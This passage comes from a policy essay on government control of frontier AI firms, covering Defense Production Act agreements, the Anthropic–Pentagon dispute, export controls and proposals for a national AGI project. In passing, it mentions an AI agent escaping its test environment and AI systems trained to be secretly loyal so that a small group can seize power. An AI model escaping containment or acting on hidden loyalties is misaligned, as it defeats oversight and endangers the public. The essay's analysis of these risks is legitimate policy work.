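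Before approving an agreement under section 708, the attorney general must find that the companies could not reasonably achieve its purpose without it. The current and former heads of the Antitrust Division have both suggested that existing law already permits joint safety work. If they are right, the companies do not need section 708, and the attorney general may be unable to make that finding. He could reply that the companies have held back from joint work in practice, as the Frontier Model Forum's director testified about distillation.

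An agreement on computing power also has a precedent. Under the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, shipping companies promise in advance to give the military part of their capacity in a crisis. AI companies could similarly promise computing power for cyber defence or for testing dangerous models. Suppose a company used half its computing power for capability research, pledged 10 percent of its total, and met the pledge entirely from the research half. Its research would lose a fifth of its computing power. If the company's total doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, this would set the research back by about two months.

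Such a pledge fits the Act well because it adds to the supply of something the government needs. An agreement to divide chips among the companies for their own commercial use would not fit well, and the attorney general could easily name a less anticompetitive alternative, such as having the government rent what it needs.

An agreement to slow down is the hardest kind to justify under section 708. Its supporters could point out that the section applies to agreements that "help provide for the national defense" and does not exclude limits on output, whereas the law on joint research ventures does. If a new model can find weaknesses in thousands of computer systems, releasing it later helps protect infrastructure by giving defenders time to repair them. The breach-of-contract defence also suggests that Congress expected some agreements to keep customers from getting what they had ordered.

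Opponents could argue that Congress wrote the Act to help the country produce more, and that the heading of section 708 refers to "preparedness programs and expansion of production capacity and supply". In recent years, the Supreme Court has often required clear authority from Congress before officials make decisions of great economic importance. In February 2026, it held that a 1977 emergency law did not let Trump impose tariffs. The justices might likewise doubt that Congress meant a 1950 law about industrial production to let competitors restrain the country's fastest-growing industry.

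Approval would probably depend on the details. A 60-day delay after a model failed a hacking test would have a clear link to national defense if the companies used the time to repair the systems the model could attack. It would also restrict competition less than a permanent cap on training compute, so the attorney general could approve it more easily. An open-ended promise to go slower would probably be rejected, because the companies could not show that no milder restriction would work.

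The defence would cover a slowdown agreement only if the president initiated it, and Trump opposes slowing down. The attorney general would also have to consult the FTC, whose chairman distrusts the companies' request for an exemption, though the FTC has no veto. Participation is voluntary, so a company that preferred to race could stay out.

Section 708 protects the public much more than the Schiff–Banks bill would, because officials must approve an agreement, supervise it and publish their reasons. But this process is slower and depends on one administration's goodwill.

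### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the government used quicker methods against individual companies. Anthropic had a contract to supply Claude to the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic did not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it agreed to the department's terms within a few days.

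Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated Anthropic as a danger. The first threat also had a weak legal basis if the department wanted a model that Anthropic did not sell. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a blog post by jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier AI company, says it is still unclear how the Act could have applied.

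Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Congress created the designation power mainly to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems, for example through hidden functions in foreign equipment.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under another statute, because it did not want to interfere with military purchasing during a conflict. The department could therefore keep Anthropic out of its own contracts while other agencies kept using Claude. Both rulings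 were preliminary, so neither decided whether the designations were lawful.

The dispute affected competition over safety, although it was not about the pace of development. The Pentagon, a very large customer, had punished a company for its restrictions and then signed a contract with its rival OpenAI. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, so the Pentagon did not simply reward the less careful company. Still, other companies had reason to expect that a public refusal would lose them business.

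### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Four months later, the government pressed Anthropic in the opposite direction, toward more caution. Export controls took two of its models, including Claude Fable 5, off the market in June and kept them off until the company had worked with officials on stronger security.

Export law suits this kind of intervention because it lets officials act quickly and with little explanation. The Commerce Department can impose a licensing requirement on a single company by sending it a letter, without first publishing a rule. Congress also exempted most such decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging agency action in court. A restriction on foreign access can affect Americans too, because a company with millions of accounts cannot easily tell which users are foreign and may have to switch a model off for everyone.

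This was a poor way to limit an industry, though it may have been the right decision about a dangerous model, because rivals could not tell exactly which capability had triggered it or whether their next model would be treated the same way. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 suggests that officials applied a rough common standard. If so, publishing that standard would have let companies plan for it.

### Soft nationalization

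If such interventions accumulate, they may amount to soft nationalization, in which the government controls the parts of a company's work that affect national security without having to own it. The government can place inspectors inside the company, require background checks for staff, restrict who may use a model, decide which research is secret, allocate chips or buy shares. Each measure may look like ordinary regulation, but together they can leave a private company with little freedom over its most important decisions.

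Those who expect soft nationalization think it more likely than a full takeover, because the parent companies of some frontier AI developers are worth more than a trillion dollars each and American officials generally prefer private competition. They also expect the government to avoid slowing American research unless rivals such as China agree to slow theirs. They think soft nationalization would give the government control without necessarily slowing the companies.

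The events of 2026 support the first part of this prediction. Within eight months, the government used a contract dispute, export controls, testing agreements and an accord, but it did not take over any company. However, these measures did not follow a plan. One office punished Anthropic for its safeguards in February, and another demanded stronger safeguards in June.

### Favouritism between rivals

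The more an official can do for or against a single company, the more each company gains from pleasing that official. Past use of the Defense Production Act gives reason for concern. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that money under the Act has gone to projects supported by Republicans, most recently a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Two weeks earlier, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) had announced up to $150 million for refineries. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries under an expanding definition of national defense.

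In AI, officials could do more harm by redirecting chips than by giving out money. jhallard imagines a government that sorts companies by capability and compliance, then pressures chip suppliers and electricity providers to favour the compliant ones. A company whose chips were delayed might fall behind before any court heard its case.

The House bill would bar Title III money from any company in which the president, the vice president, certain officials or their close relatives own at least 20 percent, and it would keep government shareholdings below 15 percent. Neither safeguard would stop a president from helping a company whose chief executive had supported him. A better protection is to apply the same published condition to every frontier company, just as the War Production Board stopped all car production at once.

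### Loss of staff and tacit knowledge

jhallard thinks that coercion could destroy what the government wants to control. Much of a frontier company's knowledge is tacit, meaning that its researchers use it without having written it down, for example when they judge which surprising result to trust. The most valuable researchers can also afford to leave.

In the post's thought experiment, the government first obtains an existing version of Claude, which is no longer at the frontier three months later. It then demands the latest model, but that model refuses some military requests, so the government forces Anthropic to train a version without those refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual, and three or four important people leave, probably starting with senior alignment researchers. Investors worry about political risk, so Anthropic struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered.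 The government rescues the company in exchange for board seats and ends up controlling it after it has fallen behind.

Anthropic has fared better than it does in the scenario. Nine months after the dispute with the Department of War, it had listed its shares and its best model was level with OpenAI's. This is weak evidence against the scenario, because the government never forced Anthropic to retrain a model. Tacit knowledge may also be easier to rebuild than jhallard suggests. The post cites Meta as a company that hired star researchers at enormous cost without catching up with the leading companies, but by November Meta's best model ranked fourth on Arena.

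Government pressure on one AI company is a bad substitute for a limit on all of them. A government that wants to pace AI development would not consider the company's slowdown a failure in itself. But if its alignment researchers were the first to leave, the company would become less safe as well as slower, and its competitors would keep racing. If every American company faced the same limit, researchers would have less reason to move between them, though some would still object to working under government control.

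### Secrecy

The government has good reasons to keep some information secret. A published description of how an AI agent escaped its test environment could help someone build another that does the same. But secrecy makes favouritism harder to detect, and classified projects would divide a company's staff into those who may discuss a problem and those who may not. Secrecy could also weaken pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back only if they can learn quickly when a rival has sped up, and a secret government project would make it easy for a rival to speed up unnoticed.

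Under Section 708, officials can close a meeting to the public, but they must still keep a transcript and publish the attorney general's finding. When Commerce imposes export controls on a model, it could similarly disclose which capability concerned it and withhold the technical details.

### Constitutional limits

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had earlier decided against giving presidents that power in labour disputes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's authorization and weakest when he acts against its will.

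By that standard, a priority order for an existing AI service would have a strong legal basis, but an order to hand over a company or its model weights would not, because Congress let the Act's requisition power expire in 1953. A separate 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain compulsory orders for the armed forces. Its drafters had factories and mines in mind, and a court might not apply it to a model's weights. If the president ordered companies to stop training and had no statute to support the order, he would be in much the same legal position as Truman.

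The government replies that it rarely needs to seize anything. A threat can work before a judge rules on it, so a ruling helps a company only if the company can resist until then. The measures against Anthropic were in place for four weeks before Judge Lin blocked them.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so a company could probably demand payment if officials copied its model weights for their own use. This requirement would not prevent the government from taking the weights, but the payment could be enormous.

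A slowdown would probably cost the government much less. In 1942, the War Production Board closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for mines that mattered more to the war. The owners sued for compensation, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), because the government had not taken possession of the mines and wartime restrictions often cause losses that go uncompensated. AI companies could answer that the danger they are being asked to reduce is not a war. But a temporary limit that still let them sell their existing models would take less from them than the closure took from the mine owners.

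The First Amendment applies most clearly when officials punish a company for what it has said, as Judge Lin thought they had done to Anthropic. Whether it also protects a model's behaviour is unsettled. Anthropic could argue that choosing what Claude will refuse to write is like a publisher choosing what to print, so an order to remove those refusals would force it to express something it rejects. The government could answer that it is buying a tool and may specify how the tool works. That answer is strong when the company is free to decline the sale, but weaker when an emergency order forces it to accept. A limit on training compute would raise less of a speech problem because it restricts a company's use of computers regardless of what its models write.

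## One national project in place of several companies

Requiring AI companies to fill Army orders first, or restricting exports of their models, still leaves American companies competing with each other. The government could end that competition by combining the leading companies' research in one national project. Supporters expect a single project to be easier to slow down and harder to steal from. Critics worry about who would control it and how China would react.

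### Three kinds of project

The best-known version is a state laboratory modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs under US Army control between 1942 and 1945. The government would own the facilities and the AI models, and its officials would decide what to build. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) works out how to run such a project safely but takes no position on whether it is likely or desirable.

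A consortium would leave the companies in private hands but have them work together under a government contract. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described this version in 2024 in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He thinks the AI companies, the large cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. Its relationship with the Pentagon would be much like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Aschenbrenner predicts that the companies will "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his).

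Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a five-phase partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. The governments would first agree on a pilot project, then build a computing cluster and train one frontier model, and, if that went well, pay for larger clusters. In the fourth phase they would absorb the remaining private and national projects; until then, the partnership would add a competitor without removing any. In the fifth, they could negotiate monitoring agreements with adversaries. Belfield compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and the United States keeps control, though he admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

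### What has become of the proposals

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, endorsed a national project in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's top recommendation, according to MeriTalk, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI and cloud companies, so despite the name, its plan was closer to a consortium than to a state laboratory. Two commissioners discussed the proposal with Axios (2025) the following February, when neither Congress nor the Trump administration wanted to regulate AI much.

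*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, notes that by May 2026 the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided the trillions of dollars he expected, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a national AI project. Several senators have proposed that federal agencies study "potential nationalization", which falls far short of ordering it. Aschenbrenner's forecasts run to 2028, so he may still be right. But he expected the government to act after a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure on its own. The Hugging Face attack came fairly close to that, and the White House responded with an accord that left every company in charge of its own models.

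The government also has less to contribute than it did in 1942, when no private market would have paid for an atomic bomb. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* cites Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, or about $100 billion a year today. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed roughly $1.6 trillion to computing power, enough to fund 16 years at that rate. Belfield considers nationalization very unlikely, because the government would have to buy the companies for trillions of dollars or seize them against strong legal and political opposition.

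### The case for a single project

Aschenbrenner's main claims about safety and security are that a single project would remove the commercial pressure to rush, protect model weights from foreign spies, and let the United States use part of its lead to make AI safe.

The claim about commercial pressure is the strongest. In Gan's model, a company without rivals would accept a delay on the same terms as several companies under a common rule. A merger also reduces the number of organisations that could make a fatal mistake. If five companies each had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a merged project would be safer as long as its risk stayed below their combined 9.6 percent. But it might use the five companies' chips to build something more dangerous than any one of them could build alone.

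The research group Forethought replies in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that regulation could also restrain racing between separate companies, and that teams inside one project might still race. The nuclear weapons programme gives some support to the second point. In 1952, the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the two spent decades competing to design warheads. However, both worked for the government, which could order them to stop.

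The security claim is right that private companies have weak security. RAND researchers have defined five levels of protection for model weights, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The highest levels, meant to stop foreign governments, might require work in windowless secure rooms, intrusive background checks and limits on travel. If only one company imposed these measures, it would lose researchers to its rivals.

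A law could impose the same requirements on every company without merging them. Forethought adds that a merged project would have fewer security systems to defend, but would attract more determined attacks and, if it were big enough, could have more people and buildings to protect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project that relied on existing supply chains could end up installing Chinese components designed for spying or sabotage, and that replacing those supply chains would take years. The Army did not keep spies out of the Manhattan Project. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, which it then copied.

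### Whether a merged project would go slower

Aschenbrenner's third claim, that a single project could use its lead to work on safety, depends on whether the project would choose to slow down. A merger could speed up research at first because it would pool the companies' chips. Three companies with equal computing power would together have three times as much as one, equivalent to about five months of lead by the Institute for Progress's figures and six to eleven months by Astral Codex Ten's.

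However, a merged project would have to combine incompatible software, vet its staff and move them to secure sites. Belfield expects strict security to hurt recruitment and slow research. A citizenship requirement would exclude many of the Chinese-origin researchers who have stayed in the United States. Forethought also expects more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas. The project would therefore probably lose time at first, but might make it up later.

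The project's purpose probably matters more than its efficiency. Congress would find it hard to pause a project it had created to beat China, even with a long lead. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. The war with Japan gave the others a reason to continue, and rivalry with the Soviet Union later provided another.

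Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national project to be able to abandon the race if it cannot make AI safe. The project would set limits on risk in advance, stop when it reached them, and have to demonstrate safety before each new stage. A board of technical experts, with legal power from Congress, would have to approve important steps such as training a new model. A merged project with such a board might well move more slowly than competing companies. The board would need its powers from the start, because a successful project would have the influence to resist them later.

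### How China might respond

Forethought thinks that merging the American companies might prompt China to combine its own, try harder to steal model weights or even blockade Taiwan. The American lead could then shrink even though the companies had pooled their chips. Forethought concedes that the lead would grow if China lacked the computing power to respond, which is plausible while American companies have so many more chips.

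Belfield thinks including allies would make a project less threatening. If China feared a surprise attack with advanced AI, it could be somewhat reassured that Washington would first have to secretly persuade several governments and companies. This reassurance would be limited if, as he also expects, the US government made most decisions and merely consulted its partners. Britain had a similar experience with the Manhattan Project. It contributed research and scientists, but after the war the United States refused to share the bomb.

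### Who would control the project

Forethought's strongest objection is that a single project would concentrate too much power. Competition forces companies to sell their best models, which gives everyone else tools almost as good as the developers' own, but a single project could keep its best model for itself. It would also work closely with the White House, whereas five companies must share the president's attention and have their own interests to defend. In the worst case, a small group could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to it and then use them to seize power, and few people outside the project would know enough to notice.

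Aschenbrenner thinks private control is more dangerous than government control, because a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He notes that the public already trusts the government with nuclear weapons, and that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders restrain it. He argues that giving several companies their own nuclear arsenals would not make the country safer.

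This is a good argument for government supervision, but supervision does not require a merger. Aschenbrenner also relies on a safeguard that AI could remove. He notes that a company executive planning a coup would not need employees' cooperation, because AI systems would have replaced most of them. For the same reason, a president with a loyal army of AI systems would not need officers' cooperation.

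Belfield ranks a private project, a national project and an allied project on seven qualities. The national project comes first for security but last for avoiding misuse, peacefulness and avoiding an adversarial race. The private project comes first for feasibility but last for legitimacy, security and safety. Adding up the ranks, where lower is better, gives the allied project 10 and the private and national projects 16 each. The ranks are Belfield's own judgements, and the totals weight all seven qualities equally, including feasibility, where the allied project comes last.

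Congress could limit a merged project's power by law. For example, it could forbid the project to lobby or to invest in media companies, and require it to let many firms adapt and sell its models. Forethought argues that such limits are easier to abandon than competition, because a monopoly can survive without the limits. Mainly for this reason, it guesses that a merger would do more harm than good, but it calls the question very uncertain.

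### Finding and correcting mistakes

Rival companies have the skill and a commercial reason to find faults in each other's models. Outsiders can notice problems too, as Hugging Face did in July. A national project would have to rely much more on its own staff to find them.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model shows a dangerous ability on a set list. The project would set these reporting thresholds well below the level of danger at which it must stop. Employees could challenge a decision anonymously through a representative, and somebody would have to resolve the complaint rather than just record it. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, the government's channel for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time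 such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Faster warnings help only if the leaders are willing to believe them. Secrecy makes this harder, because fewer people can check a mistaken assumption. Belfield cites the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. A single project would still have one advantage over separate companies, because its safety reviewers could see every team's work without having to protect one company's trade secrets from another.

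A single project would also be the easiest arrangement to halt, since one order would be enough, but the merger would be much harder to undo. Aschenbrenner expects private companies to develop civilian uses of superintelligence once the danger has passed, as they did with nuclear power. But the government kept its monopoly on reactors until 1954 and did not let private companies own nuclear fuel until 1964, almost two decades after the war.

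Competition can return sooner if an outside company survives. In 2006, with the Pentagon's support, Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their government launch businesses in United Launch Alliance. The joint venture's rockets were reliable but expensive, and it launched nearly all large American military satellites until SpaceX won the right to compete in 2015. SpaceX could challenge it because other customers had paid for its rockets in the meantime. If a national AI project controlled all the advanced chips, no such challenger could develop.

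A national AI project would in one respect be easier to split up than a rocket company, because the government could give each successor a copy of the same model. But the people running the project would have to give up their monopoly, and they could use the most capable AI in the world to help them keep it.

### The AI Futures Project's Plans A to D

Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes one way the AI Futures Project classifies strategies. The project sorts them by how much governments control and whether the leading developers care about alignment, rather than by the number of companies.

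| Plan | Who is in charge | What they try to do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and Chinese governments, through a verified agreement | Slow AI development down in both countries |
| B | The US government, without a strong international agreement | Build a lead of at least a year, then spend it on alignment research |
| C | One or more companies that are somewhat concerned about alignment | Get ahead, then use the time gained for alignment research |
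| D | Companies racing one another, led by one that is unconcerned about alignment | Build superintelligence first |

The government could carry out Plan B through a single national project or through several cooperating companies. Marsh prefers Plan B to Plans C and D because he thinks that, without government oversight, at least one company would probably rush into building a misaligned superintelligence. But he thinks Plan B is far worse than Plan A because it would concentrate power, could include sabotage of Chinese AI projects, and lacks a good way for the race to end. The United States could use superintelligence to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems that might be misaligned. China could escalate toward war before either happened. The two countries could also make a deal later, but by then there would be many more chips to monitor.

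Plan A, the AI Futures Project's preferred option, does not require companies to merge. The group's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a world in which an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would continue to train and sell models, but only in data centres that both countries could inspect. The governments would raise a shared limit on capability, then hold it at about the level of the greatest human experts while researchers worked on alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's aim of "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely".

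A reader commenting on the announcement doubted that governments would leave such a dangerous technology in private hands, and argued that a deal with China would therefore require a government takeover. Government control might make a deal easier to negotiate, but inspections do not require it. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects privately owned nuclear plants in countries such as Japan. China's consent is a bigger obstacle, and the scenario's own writers give Plan A or something like it only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

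Marsh's ranking depends heavily on his belief that superintelligence is close and very dangerous. Even for readers who share that belief, ranking Plan A first does not support a national project. If an agreement with China is the best outcome, a project designed to defeat China may make that agreement harder to reach.

### Two or three licensed companies

The government could also license two or three companies to train the most capable models and keep everyone else below a set level of capability. Each licensed company would have a competitor able to check its claims, and inspectors would have fewer places to visit. In Gan's model, going from three companies to two reduces the pressure to race, but much of it remains, so the licenses would still need a common limit on speed.

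| Test | One national project | Two or three licensed companies | Several companies under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to race | No commercial race at home, but perhaps a fiercer one with China | Moderate, and easier to monitor | Depends on how strictly the government enforces the rule |
| Ability to detect errors | Relies mainly on internal critics | At least one expert rival | Several expert rivals |
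| Risk that one group seizes power | Highest | Lower, if the companies are independent of each other and of the president | Lowest, unless one company gets far ahead |
| Ease of reversal | One order can halt work, but the merger is hard to undo | The government can issue more licences, but new companies start far behind | Congress can repeal the rule, and the companies remain |

Forethought suggests two ways to limit the leader's power. The government could require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one, so that no lead could grow too long. Or a central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety testing, then share models just behind the frontier with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Both would spread power more widely, but they would also put powerful model weights in more places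 where spies could steal them.

Choosing the companies would cause the most trouble. If Washington licensed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, Meta and xAI would lose their place at the frontier, and the three winners would depend on the officials who could revoke their licences. A president could control all three almost as completely as he or she could control a single project. Congress could reduce this danger by publishing the criteria, reopening the competition every few years and letting courts review each decision. Three licences would also be safer than two, because the government could suspend one company without giving another a monopoly.

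Licensing only a few companies makes the most sense if inspectors cannot keep up with every company. The United States now has only about five frontier AI companies, so a common rule could cover all of them without the government having to choose which ones to license.
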